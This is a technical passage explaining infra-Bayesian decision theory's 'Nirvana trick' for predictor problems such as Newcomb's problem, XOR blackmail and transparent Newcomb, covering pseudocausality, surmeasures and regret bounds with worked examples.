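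The reason for using deterministic policies also becomes weaker, but it doesn't go away. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box 99.95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. If rewards are scaled so that \$0 is 0 and \$1,001,000 is 1, and Nirvana has a reward of 1, the worst case for this mixture is only 50 cents better than for always taking one box. In the infinite version, the mixture was infinitely better.

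### Replacing the reward with missing probability

Gelb's version uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the agent wants a low loss and Murphy wants a high one. Its basic object is a *contribution*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. Formally, it is a function $\theta:X\to[0,1]$, where $X$ is a finite set and $\sum_{x}\theta(x)\le 1$. Gelb interprets the shortfall from 1 as the probability of a logical contradiction.

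A *supracontribution* is a set of contributions that satisfies four conditions. It contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome weight 0. It also contains all limits of its members and all mixtures of them. Finally, if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one. The expected loss is the worst that Murphy can do within the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[L]=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sum_{x}\theta(x)\,L(x).$$

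Adding smaller contributions to the set makes no difference to this maximum, because taking weight away can't increase the loss.

The word "fuzzy" in the theory's name refers to partial membership. An ordinary set either contains a distribution or doesn't, but a supracontribution may contain only a scaled-down version of it. If the distribution has to be scaled down to 30% of its weight, for example, it is a member to degree 0.3.

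Gelb uses these sets to build a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of a world with a hidden state. The state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. In a fuzzy supra-POMDP, the state and action determine a supracontribution instead of these probabilities, and Murphy chooses a member of it.

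When Gelb models a predictor this way, the hidden state holds Murphy's guess $\rho$ for the current round and the observations $h$ so far. The transition is

$$T\big((\rho,h),a\big)=\begin{cases}\{\nu(\rho,h)\}^{\downarrow} & \text{if } a=\rho(h),\\[2pt] \{0\} & \text{if } a\neq\rho(h).\end{cases}$$

In the first case, $\nu$ gives the probabilities of the next observation for an agent that follows $\rho$, and the state keeps the same guess. The arrow means that the set also includes all smaller contributions. In the second case, the agent has contradicted the guess, and only the zero contribution is available, so that branch loses all its probability and adds nothing to the expected loss.

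This has the same effect as sending the probability to an imaginary state with loss 0. To see it in terms of utility, set $U=1-L$ and let $m$ be the missing probability. Then

$$1-\sum_x\theta(x)L(x)\;=\;\sum_x\theta(x)U(x)+m,$$

so each unit of missing probability counts as utility 1. It is essential here that Murphy maximises loss. If Gelb had used the same construction with rewards and a minimum, missing probability would count as reward 0, and Murphy would try to create contradictions.

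Gelb's version is slightly more generous than a reward of 1 from step $t$ onwards. She calculates the loss over complete histories, so a history that ends in contradiction loses its probability along with any losses the agent suffered earlier. Suppose the agent has a loss of 0.8 in the first of two rounds and is certain to contradict Murphy in the second. If Nirvana only paid the maximum from then on, the agent's average loss would be 0.4, but in Gelb's version it is 0. The factor $\gamma^t$ therefore drops out of the condition:

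| Version | Agent's utility when Murphy guesses wrong | Murphy gains nothing from a wrong guess if |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite reward | infinite, for any $p>0$ | $p>0$ |
| Reward 1 forever | $(1-p)W+p\gamma^{t}$ | $(1-p)W+p\gamma^{t}\ge V$ |
| Missing probability | $(1-p)W+p$ | $(1-p)W+p\ge V$ |

### Two problems with probability missing

In XOR blackmail, Gelb sets the loss at 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing \$1,000 and 1 for losing \$1,000,000. With two policies and two possible guesses, there are four cases:

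| Agent's policy | Hard-coded | Probability lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | 0.99 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

If Murphy guesses "refuse" for an agent that pays, the letter arrives only if there are termites, which has probability 0.01. The agent then pays and contradicts the guess, so this case adds no loss. In the other 99% of cases there are no termites and no letter, so the loss is also 0. Murphy does better by guessing correctly, which causes a loss of 0.01099.

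If the guess is "pay" and the agent refuses, the letter arrives with probability 0.99, and the refusal removes all of that probability. The remaining 0.01 is the case with termites and no letter. Murphy gets a loss of 0.01 from either guess, so the maximum loss from refusing is 0.01. The maximum loss from paying is 0.01099, so the agent refuses.

So XOR blackmail doesn't need an infinite Nirvana, even though an agent that pays has only a 1% chance of exposing the wrong guess "refuse". In the other 99% of cases, that guess does the agent no harm. In the deterrence condition, $W$ is 1 and $V$ is 0.98901, so Murphy would have no reason to guess wrong even if $p$ were much smaller.

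The margin is smaller in counterfactual mugging. In Gelb's version the coin is fair, the payment is \$100 and the prize is \$10,000. She assigns loss 0 to winning the prize, 1 to paying the \$100, and $\alpha=1-100/10{,}100\approx 0.990$ to getting nothing.

Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If Murphy hard-codes "pay", the agent loses \$100 on heads and wins the prize on tails, so the expected loss is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5$. If Murphy hard-codes "refuse", the agent contradicts the guess on heads, and that half of the probability disappears. On tails the agent gets nothing, so the expected loss is $0.5\,\alpha\approx 0.495$. Murphy therefore prefers the correct guess by only 0.005.

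Suppose the policy is to refuse. If Murphy hard-codes "pay", the heads half contributes no loss and the agent wins the prize on tails, so the expected loss is 0. If Murphy hard-codes "refuse", the agent gets nothing either way, and the expected loss is $\alpha$, about 0.990. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.5 for paying and about 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays.

Even a slight bias towards tails can make the agent overestimate its loss. If heads has probability $q$, an agent that pays has an expected loss of $q$ under the correct guess and $(1-q)\alpha$ under the wrong one. Murphy switches to the wrong guess once $q$ falls below about 49.75%. At 49%, the agent still chooses to pay, but it expects a loss of about 0.505 instead of the true 0.49.

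### Copied robots

Kosoy has also applied the trick to a problem in which Nirvana has to be finite. She was responding to a puzzle about what subjective probability means when someone can copy minds. Her model is a population of robots, each an ordinary learning agent. The environment can copy a robot, including its memories, and Kosoy asks what a robot picked at random from the population should believe.

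Copying distorts what the robots remember. Suppose a robot can be in a red or a green state and has three actions. The first moves it to red or green with equal probability. The second copies it if it is red, and the third copies it if it is green. If all the robots alternate between the first action and the second, two thirds of them will remember any given use of the first action as having led to red. If they alternate between the first action and the third, only one third will.

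The probabilities that a typical robot finds in its memory therefore depend on what the robots do *afterwards*. No ordinary environment can represent this. The copying in effect produces a policy-dependent environment without a predictor.

Kosoy's hypothesis lets Murphy choose a time $n$ and guess the robots' policy up to that time. A simulation then runs the population under the guessed policy until time $n$ and picks one robot's history at random. The real robot receives the observations from that history in order. It goes to Nirvana if it ever acts differently from the guess, or after time $n$, when the sampled history runs out.

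This last rule is why Kosoy gives Nirvana a reward of 1. Every choice of $n$ leads to Nirvana eventually, so an infinite reward would make every policy infinitely good, and the robot couldn't choose between them. With a reward of 1, reaching Nirvana after time $n$ adds only about $\gamma^n$, which Murphy can make as small as necessary by choosing a large $n$. At $\gamma=0.99$, Nirvana is worth about 0.37 from step 100 onwards and about 0.00004 from step 1,000 onwards.

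Kosoy argues that if the robots can learn this hypothesis, their average expected utility will eventually be at least close to the best value the hypothesis allows. This requires $1/(1-\gamma)$ to be large and the time to be much later than that many steps. She thinks the same should hold for a weighted average with any fixed rule for setting the weights, so the robots wouldn't need to settle on one correct way of counting copies. She also expects the guaranteed value to equal the best average any policy could achieve, but she hasn't checked this.

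## When does the trick fail?

The trick fails when a wrong guess keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could prove the guess wrong. Murphy can then guess wrong without risk of sending the agent to Nirvana, so it makes no difference how good Nirvana is.

Kosoy and Appel's example is *transparent Newcomb*, in which the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses. One box always holds \$1. Omega puts \$100 in the other box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take only that one. Otherwise Omega leaves it empty.

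### A full box that never appears

A policy now has two parts, one for a full box and one for an empty box. The policy "one/both" means taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty, and the names of the other three policies follow the same pattern.

Suppose the agent's policy is one/both and Omega never makes mistakes. The real Omega fills the box and the agent gets \$100. But Murphy can choose the environment that hard-codes the guess both/both. The box is empty there, so the agent takes both boxes, which matches the guess, and gets \$1. The agent would contradict the guess only if it saw a full box, which never happens in this environment.

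| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one/one or one/both | Hard-coded: both/one | Hard-coded: both/both | Worst case | With the real Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | \$100 | \$0 | ∞ | \$0 | \$100 |
| one/both | \$100 | ∞ | \$1 | \$1 | \$100 |
| both/one | ∞ | \$0 | ∞ | \$0 | \$0 |
| both/both | ∞ | ∞ | \$1 | \$1 | \$1 |

The policies one/both and both/both tie for the best worst case, \$1, so a maximin agent has no reason to prefer one/both to both/both, even though one/both would really earn \$100. The agent even ranks one/one, which would also earn \$100, below both/both.

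Now suppose Omega makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, filling a box it meant to leave empty or the reverse. If Murphy hard-codes both/both but the agent follows one/both, the box is full with probability $\varepsilon$. The agent then takes one box, which contradicts the hard-coded policy and sends it to Nirvana, so its expected utility is infinite. Murphy therefore has to guess correctly, and one/both is worth $100(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$ dollars. At an error rate of 1%, that is \$99.01, compared with \$2 for both/both.

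The value of the wrong guess is infinite at any error rate above zero, even one in a trillion, but only \$1 at zero. The agent's worst case for one/both therefore climbs towards \$100 as Omega gets more accurate, but falls to \$1 when Omega becomes perfect.

### The pseudocausal condition

Kosoy and Appel use the belief functions of the Maximin UDT theorem, which give the set of Murphy's options for each policy, to describe exactly which problems have this defect. They require a belief function to meet nine conditions to count as a hypothesis. Most of these conditions keep the individual sets well behaved or make the sets for different policies fit together. None requires the sets to come from ordinary environments.

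One can write down a belief function for transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega by putting the agent's own policy into the policy slot. Apart from some points that Kosoy and Appel add for tidiness, each set has one member:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Theta(\text{one/one})=\Theta(\text{one/both})&=\{\text{full, takes one, \$100}\}\\
\Theta(\text{both/one})&=\{\text{empty, takes one, \$0}\}\\
\Theta(\text{both/both})&=\{\text{empty, takes both, \$1}\}
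\end{aligned}$$

This describes the problem correctly. The difficulty is turning it into a set of ordinary environments. Some environment in the set would have to produce "empty, takes both, \$1" for an agent whose policy is both/both. An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent does, and an agent with the policy one/both does the same thing when the box is empty. So the environment would have to produce the same outcome for that agent, but $\Theta(\text{one/both})$ doesn't contain it.

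The *pseudocausal* condition rules out such mismatches. Let $m$ be an outcome distribution, $\operatorname{supp}(m)$ the outcomes to which it gives positive probability, and $F(\pi')$ the outcomes without Nirvana that are compatible with the policy $\pi'$. Then for all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$m\in\Theta(\pi)\ \text{ and }\ \operatorname{supp}(m)\subseteq F(\pi')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\in\Theta(\pi').$$

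If Murphy may choose a distribution against one policy, and nothing in that distribution conflicts with a second policy, then Murphy may choose it against the second policy too. If the distribution comes with a weight and a constant, they must stay the same. Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis without Nirvana *pseudocausal* if it meets this condition and *acausal* if it need not.

Perfect transparent Newcomb violates the condition when $\pi$ is both/both and $\pi'$ is one/both. Adding the missing outcome to $\Theta(\text{one/both})$ would satisfy the condition for this pair, but it would also give Murphy the \$1 outcome that caused the problem in the table.

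The violation disappears when the error rate is above zero. Under any policy, the agent has a nonzero probability of finding the box full and a nonzero probability of finding it empty, so each outcome distribution includes what the policy does in both cases. No distribution for one policy is then compatible with another policy.

Kosoy and Appel also classify ordinary Newcomb, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus as pseudocausal. In all four, the agent has some chance of exposing a wrong guess, whichever policy Murphy hard-codes.

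### Bad situations and good ones

The trick can work even when the predictor is perfect. Kosoy and Appel's rule of thumb is that a perfect predictor causes trouble when the agent has to make a good situation worse to make it possible, but not when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising.

Brittany Gelb gives an example of each, in which one box always holds \$1,000 and the other holds \$1,000,000 or nothing. In her *empty-box dependent* version, Omega leaves the second box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An agent that finds the box empty can take the \$1,000 or leave with nothing. Leaving with nothing gives up \$1,000, but an agent with that policy never finds the box empty.

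Murphy would like to guess that such an agent takes both boxes when the second is empty. But the second box is then empty, so the agent contradicts the guess by leaving the \$1,000 behind. The best policy, both/one in the notation above, is to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. This earns \$1,001,000 from a perfect Omega, and the agent in Gelb's model chooses it.

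Her *full-box dependent* version is Kosoy and Appel's problem with larger sums. Omega fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A full box is the good situation, and leaving the \$1,000 behind makes it slightly worse. If Murphy guesses that the agent would take both, the second box stays empty, so the agent never gets the chance to leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing it full.

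Gelb sets the loss at 0 for \$1,000,000, 0.999 for \$1,000 and 1 for nothing. In her model, both policies that take two boxes when the second is empty have a worst-case loss of 0.999, and the other two have a worst-case loss of 1. The agent's choice when it sees a full box doesn't affect these numbers, although that is the only choice Omega considers. An agent could have no regret in the model and still lose almost \$1,000,000 in every round.

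The same pattern occurs in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. If Murphy guesses that he won't pay, the man stays in the desert, where he can't show that he would have paid.

Kosoy and Appel's formal condition is stricter than their rule of thumb. In the empty-box version, an agent with the policy both/one finds the second box full and takes both. That outcome is compatible with the policy both/both, but it isn't in that policy's set, because an agent with the policy both/both finds the second box empty. The belief function therefore isn't strictly pseudocausal. The violation does no harm, because the missing outcome is better for the agent than the one already in the set, so Murphy wouldn't choose it.

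Gelb's definition of pseudocausality avoids this by taking losses into account. A problem is pseudocausal in her sense if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with $\pi^*$ is also optimal. The empty-box version meets this condition. The full-box version does not, because neither of its optimal policies, one/one and one/both, qualifies. The outcome "empty, takes both" is compatible with one/both but comes from the much worse policy both/both. Similarly, "empty, takes one" is compatible with one/one but comes from the much worse policy both/one.

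### When repetition is enough

Gelb's third version is the full-box one with a fallible Omega. If Omega predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one full, it still fills that box with probability $\varepsilon$. It never leaves the box empty when the agent would take only that box. She assumes $\varepsilon$ is below 0.999, since at higher error rates the agent would do better to take both boxes.

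With infinite Nirvana, any such error rate would make the agent take one box when it sees a full one. In Gelb's model, a contradiction only removes probability, and a single round isn't enough to produce this behavior. She sets the loss at 0 for \$1,001,000, about 0.001 for \$1,000,000 and about 0.999 for \$1,000. Suppose Murphy hard-codes both/both and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. An agent that follows both/both gets \$1,000 in 99% of cases and \$1,001,000 in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.989. An agent that follows one/both also gets \$1,000 in 99% of cases. In the rest it contradicts the guess, which adds no loss, so its expected loss is also 0.989 and the two policies tie.

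Over many rounds, the tie breaks. An agent that follows both/both never contradicts the guess, so its average loss stays at 0.989. Against one/both, every wrong guess removes another 1% of the remaining probability, and Murphy has to limit the number of wrong guesses. If Murphy chooses that number as well as possible, the worst-case average losses are:

| Rounds | both/both | one/both |
|---|---|---|
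| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | 0.004 |

In the first hundred rounds or so, Murphy does best by guessing wrong every time. With 1,000 rounds, Murphy guesses wrong in about a hundred of them and correctly in the rest. The loss for one/both eventually falls to 0.001, the policy's actual loss against this Omega.

Gelb proves a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that the agent faces the same problem $\nu$ in endless episodes, each with the same finite number of steps and with finitely many possible actions and observations. In each episode, Omega responds only to the agent's policy for that episode, and the loss for the episode is between 0 and 1. Let $L_\gamma$ be the discounted average of these losses, with $\gamma$ applied once per episode, and let $M_\nu$ be the supra-POMDP that she builds from $\nu$ (the model in which Murphy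 picks a new guess for each episode). If $\nu$ is pseudocausal in her sense, then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\Big|\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{M_\nu}[L_\gamma]-\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[L_\gamma]\Big|=0.$$

So the lowest loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the real problem. The theorem's second part matters more for an agent that acts on the model. If a family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss in $M_\nu$ as $\gamma$ tends to 1, it also comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss in $\nu$.

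The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. Suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$ in every episode, with true loss $L^*$ per episode. Murphy can raise the loss above $L^*$ only by guessing wrong. If a wrong guess did so without any chance of contradiction, its outcomes would all be compatible with $\pi^*$ but would come from a worse policy, which pseudocausality rules out. Every harmful guess therefore removes some probability. Only finitely many of Murphy's guesses matter, so for some fixed $s<1$, at most a share $s$ of the probability survives any harmful guess.

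After $m$ harmful guesses, the total expected loss is at most $s^m$, because that is all the probability left. It is also at most

$$1-\gamma^m+\gamma^m L^*,$$

because the harmful episodes do most damage if they come first, and each has a loss of at most 1. If $m$ is large the first bound is small, and if $m$ is small the second is close to $L^*$ for a patient agent. With $s=0.99$ and $L^*=0.001$, Murphy can't force a loss above about 0.034 at $\gamma=0.9999$, or about 0.0016 at $\gamma=0.999999$.

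Gelb presents pseudocausality as a sufficient condition, but it is also necessary for the first part of the theorem. If a problem isn't pseudocausal, then for every optimal policy there is a worse policy that Murphy can hard-code without any chance of contradiction. If the agent's policy isn't optimal, Murphy can guess it correctly. Either way, the agent's loss is higher than $L^*$ in every episode. There are only finitely many policies for an episode, so the gap has a positive minimum, and no amount of patience or repetition closes it.

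### Exploration

Kosoy and Appel suggest several ways to handle a perfect Omega. One is to make the agent *explore*, which means occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended. The agent's intention is deterministic, and a coin decides in each round whether it explores. Omega knows how the coin will land. When the agent will explore, Omega expects the opposite of the intended action, so it fills a box that it would normally leave empty and empties one that it would normally fill. Murphy guesses the agent's intention, and the agent goes to Nirvana if its intention in the situation it meets differs from the guess.

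Suppose the agent intends one/both and Murphy hard-codes both/both. On a normal round, the box is empty and nothing contradicts Murphy's guess. On an exploring round, Omega expects that the agent, if shown a full box, will intend to take both boxes but take only one, so Omega fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take one. Because it is exploring, it reaches for both, but its intention has already contradicted the guess, so it goes to Nirvana.

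The trick works only if Omega takes the coin into account. If Omega ignored exploration and responded only to the hard-coded intention, the box would be empty on every round, and the agent would still be unable to prove the guess wrong.

The repair costs the agent some money. If it explores 1% of the time and Nirvana is infinite, Murphy has to guess its intention correctly. Intending one/both is then worth \$99, because on exploring rounds the agent finds an empty box and takes only that. Intending one/one is worth \$99.01, because the agent takes both boxes on those rounds and gets the \$1. Intending both/both is worth \$1.99. The agent therefore intends to take one box whatever it sees, and gives up about 1% of what a perfect Omega would have paid it. Exploring less often reduces this loss, and with infinite reward any exploration rate above zero is enough. But the agent has to know its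 own intentions accurately, and it is no longer solving quite the same problem.

### Infinitesimal chances

Kosoy and Appel prefer a repair that leaves the agent's actions unchanged. It starts from the sudden drop at $\varepsilon=0$. Suppose the agent knows that Omega's error rate is above 0 and at most 1%, but doesn't know its exact value. The set of possible environments then approaches the perfect Omega without including it. The theory requires sets to be closed, meaning they contain their limits.

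If we add the limits to the set of environments, the set then includes the perfect Omega with both/both hard-coded, and one/both is worth \$1 again. But if we first translate the environments into a belief function without Nirvana and then add the limits, one/both keeps its value. The distributions for one/both are then "full, takes one" with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and "empty, takes both" with probability $\varepsilon$, and their only new limit is the distribution that gives \$100 with certainty.

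The trick fails when a sequence of distributions that each give Nirvana some probability has a limit that gives it none. Kosoy and Appel prevent this with *surmeasures*. A surmeasure is an ordinary measure plus a label on each history that ends in Nirvana, marking that history as possible or impossible. Any such history with positive probability must be marked possible, but one with probability zero may be too. Its probability is then $0^+$, an infinitesimal smaller than any positive real number but greater than zero. Murphy avoids every surmeasure in which Nirvana is possible.

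In perfect transparent Newcomb, Murphy could still hard-code both/both against an agent that plays one/both. The box would then be empty with probability 1 but full with probability $0^+$, and if it were full, the agent would reach Nirvana. So Murphy guesses the policy correctly, and one/both is worth \$100.

To make the limits behave, Kosoy and Appel also change how they measure the distance between two measures. If $d$ is the usual distance between the measures $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their constants, the new distance is

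$$d_s=\max\big(d(m_1,m_2)+|b_1-b_2|,\ \gamma^{t}\big),$$

where $t$ is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that is possible under one and impossible under the other. (If there is no such history, the second term is zero.) As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ordinary distance between the noisy and perfect versions of the wrong guess goes to zero, but $\gamma^t$ stays where it is. The noisy versions therefore no longer have the Nirvana-free one as their limit.

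Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 1 proves that the distance $d_s$ gives the same notion of closeness as directly adding the rule that a sequence in which a particular Nirvana history is possible can't have a limit in which it is impossible. It also proves that starting with ordinary measures and adding every missing limit under $d_s$ gives exactly the space of surmeasures.

They introduce Theorem 1 by saying that three ways of avoiding the problem are equivalent, but the theorem doesn't cover exploration. It couldn't, because an exploring agent expects \$99.01 rather than \$100. Theorem 1 also doesn't relate surmeasures to acausal belief functions, although a separate theorem in the same series translates between the two.

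Surmeasures work only if Nirvana has infinite utility. If Nirvana were worth 1, an infinitesimal chance of it would add nothing to the agent's expected utility, and Murphy could ignore it. Surmeasures also make the agent's choice depend on the difference between a history with probability $0^+$ and an impossible one, which the agent could never observe because the first occurs no more often than the second.

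### Leaving out the environments

The simplest repair is to use the acausal belief function as it stands. In the perfect version of transparent Newcomb, the sets written out earlier give values of \$100 for one/one and one/both, \$0 for both/one and \$1 for both/both. The agent takes one box when the box is full, and the calculation involves no wrong guesses, so Nirvana is not needed. The Maximin UDT theorem covers this case because it translates policy-dependent environments into acausal hypotheses without requiring those hypotheses to be pseudocausal.

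The drawback is that the agent no longer has a set of ordinary environments to plan against. The belief function takes the whole policy as its input, as Omega does, and the trick was supposed to remove that dependence. This may not matter to someone who only wants the right decision, but someone who wants to use a method designed for ordinary environments still has to find a way to apply it.

Aryal and colleagues also work with the policy directly. But transparent Newcomb requires a plan for each thing the agent might see, and their program so far handles only problems without states. They say the most important remaining extension is to decisions with several steps.

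## What does the trick contribute to a regret bound?

Kosoy and Appel define regret in the same way for every belief function, with or without Nirvana. Let $V_\Theta(\pi)$ be the lowest expected utility that Murphy can force on an agent with policy $\pi$ under the hypothesis $\Theta$. The regret of $\pi$ is the best worst-case value that any policy achieves, minus the worst-case value of $\pi$:

$$R(\pi,\Theta)=\max_{\pi'}V_\Theta(\pi')-V_\Theta(\pi).$$

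A class of hypotheses is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, with this regret in place of the ordinary one.

### What low regret guarantees

Suppose a hypothesis is a set $B$ of environments, and the true environment $e$ belongs to it. The agent's expected utility in $e$ can't be lower than its worst case over $B$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U]\;\ge\;V_B(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\pi'}V_B(\pi')-R(\pi,B).$$

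The agent gets at least what the best policy for $B$ guarantees, minus the agent's regret, even if $e$ is too complicated for the agent to compute. When $e$ belongs to several of the agent's sets, the inequality holds for each of them. If one set guarantees 0.4 and another guarantees 0.7, and the agent's regret is 0.02 on the first and 0.05 on the second, the agent gets at least 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65.

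It may still do much worse than the best policy for $e$ itself. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Both roads cross a third road with steady traffic of its own. The algorithm has to learn the average numbers of trips, and it leaves the split between beach and cinema to Murphy.

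Suppose there are 1,000 leisure trips and 500 trips on the third road each day, and the lights at both crossings repeat every 60 seconds. If the lights on the beach road and the cinema road are each red for 30 seconds per cycle, then by Kosoy's formula drivers wait 250 minutes in total, wherever the residents go. If the beach road's light is red for 20 seconds and the cinema road's for 40, the total is 194 minutes when everyone goes to the beach and 361 when everyone goes to the cinema. The equal setting has the lowest worst-case total, so an algorithm that always uses it has no regret, even during a summer when nobody goes to the cinema. Kosoy accepts this weaker notion of regret because it lets her assume much less about how drivers behave.

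### Why the optimal policy learns whatever is learnable

An infra-Bayesian agent maximises the sum of its worst-case values on the hypotheses, weighted by the prior $\zeta_i$, rather than minimising its regret on each hypothesis separately. Kosoy and Appel prove in Proposition 12 that the policies that maximise this sum still learn a countable class of hypotheses if the class is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it a positive weight.

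To see why, let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for the prior at some $\gamma$, let $\pi$ be any other policy, and write $R_i$ for regret on hypothesis $i$. The best achievable value on each hypothesis doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the policy with the highest weighted value also has the lowest weighted regret:

$$\sum_i\zeta_iR_i(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_i\zeta_iR_i(\pi).$$

Regret is never negative, so no single term on the left can be larger than the whole sum. For any hypothesis $j$, therefore,

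$$R_j(\pi^*)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\zeta_j}\sum_i\zeta_iR_i(\pi).$$

Suppose hypothesis $j$ has a prior of 0.1, and some learning algorithm has a weighted regret of 0.005. Then the optimal policy's regret on hypothesis $j$ is at most 0.05. The bound only requires that such an algorithm exists, so the agent doesn't have to run it or know about it.

The remaining step is to show that a successful learner's weighted regret tends to zero when there are infinitely many hypotheses. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, which contains Kosoy and Appel's full proof, splits the prior. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, finitely many hypotheses have all but $\varepsilon$ of the weight. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the learner's regret on each of these is below $\varepsilon$, and the rest together add at most $\varepsilon$, since regret can't exceed 1. The weighted regret is then at most $2\varepsilon$.

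That proof works with limits and doesn't state the bound with $1/\zeta_j$. The explicit bound shows how slow learning can be for an unlikely hypothesis. If $\zeta_j$ is one in a million, a weighted regret of 0.005 gives a useless bound of 5,000. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 on that hypothesis, the weighted regret has to fall to $10^{-8}$.

None of this uses Nirvana. The argument relies on the value of a policy under the prior being the weighted sum of its values under the hypotheses, which Kosoy and Appel prove for belief functions without Nirvana. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* has the corresponding proposition for ordinary environments and an ordinary Bayesian agent.

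### What Murphy gains by guessing wrong

The Nirvana trick matters earlier, when someone writes the hypothesis. An agent that faces Omega can have low regret on a hypothesis and still do badly if the hypothesis's best worst-case value is far below what Omega would really pay. The trick is supposed to keep these two values close.

Suppose the agent faces the same predictor problem in every round, with a utility between 0 and 1 each time, and contradicting a guess leads to a reward of 1 in every later round. Suppose also that a harmful wrong guess costs the agent at most $\Delta$ in the round where Murphy makes it, and that the agent exposes each such guess with probability at least $p$. On average, Murphy can then make at most $1/p$ harmful guesses before the agent reaches Nirvana. No round has a weight of more than $1-\gamma$ in the discounted utility, and the agent loses nothing once it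 is in Nirvana. So wrong guesses can lower the agent's utility by at most

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{p}.$$

With $\Delta=1$ and $p=0.01$, the bound is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9999$. It is fairly tight. If correct guesses are worth 1 per round and wrong ones are worth 0, Murphy can take away 0.091 at $\gamma=0.999$ by guessing wrong every time. If $p=0$, there is no bound, because Murphy can guess wrong forever.

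Repetition therefore solves the problem with the counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for the \$100 only 1% of the time. After a single meeting, the agent valued a policy of paying at 0.0199 instead of 0.99. If it meets the same Omega in every round, $\Delta$ is 0.98, and at $\gamma=0.9999$ the policy's worst-case value is at least 0.98. If Omega asked only once in a million rounds, the agent would have to care about rewards roughly a hundred million rounds away to get within 0.01 of the true value by this bound.

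The calculation is an illustration, not a published theorem, but it agrees with Gelb's theorem about pseudocausal problems. Gelb's conditions ensure that some optimal policy has a positive $p$, since the agent can expose every harmful guess and there are only finitely many guesses. Her missing probability is at least as good for the agent as a reward of 1 from then on, so the same bound holds in her model. In the earlier case, where at most 99% of the probability survives each harmful guess and the true loss is 0.001, the calculation limits the worst-case loss to 0.011 at $\gamma=0.9999$, compared with 0.034 from the cruder pair of bounds used to explain her proof. Gelb states her result as a limit, without a rate, and the calculation suggests the gap closes in proportion to $1-\gamma$.

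With infinite Nirvana, the gap is zero at every $\gamma$ as long as $p$ is positive, so the hypothesis has the right value even if the agent isn't patient.

### From regret on the hypothesis to regret against Omega

Let $R$ be the agent's regret on the encoded hypothesis. Some policy is best against the real Omega, and its worst-case value is below its real value by at most $(1-\gamma)\Delta/p$. The agent's own worst-case value is below that by at most $R$, and its real value is at least its worst-case value. Therefore

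$$\text{regret against the real Omega}\;\le\;R+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{p}.$$

If $R$ is 0.05 and wrong guesses can reduce utility by up to 0.01, the agent's real expected utility is within 0.06 of the best possible. For this bound, only the best policy has to be able to expose wrong guesses, because any harm that Murphy does to the agent's own policy already counts towards $R$.

The term $R$ depends on how well the agent learns, and the other term is the loss from replacing Omega with a set of guesses. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega that looks at what the agent would do with a full box, that loss doesn't shrink as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

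The bound applies to real reward, although its derivation uses an imaginary one. The set contains an environment whose hard-coded policy is the one the agent actually follows. In that environment, the agent never contradicts the hard-coded policy, and its observations have the same probabilities as against the real Omega. Its expected utility there therefore equals its real expected utility, and Murphy's minimum can't be higher. In the one-off biased mugging, about half of the value 0.0199 comes from the chance of reaching Nirvana. The agent never receives that part, but its real expected utility is 0.99, so 0.0199 is still a valid lower bound.

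This reasoning fails if the environment with the agent's own policy is missing from the set, as in the badly written Newcomb hypothesis. It also fails if the real predictor doesn't behave as $\nu$ describes, because the trick builds the set of environments from that description of Omega.

### Whether the agent can learn the hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel admit that their list of solved decision problems is slightly unfair, because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. They are much more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior would learn to handle a problem it faces repeatedly. Gelb's claim about Newcomb's problem is also conditional. An agent with her model of the problem among its hypotheses can have low regret only if it converges to taking one box, and whether it can have low regret at all depends on the other hypotheses in its class.

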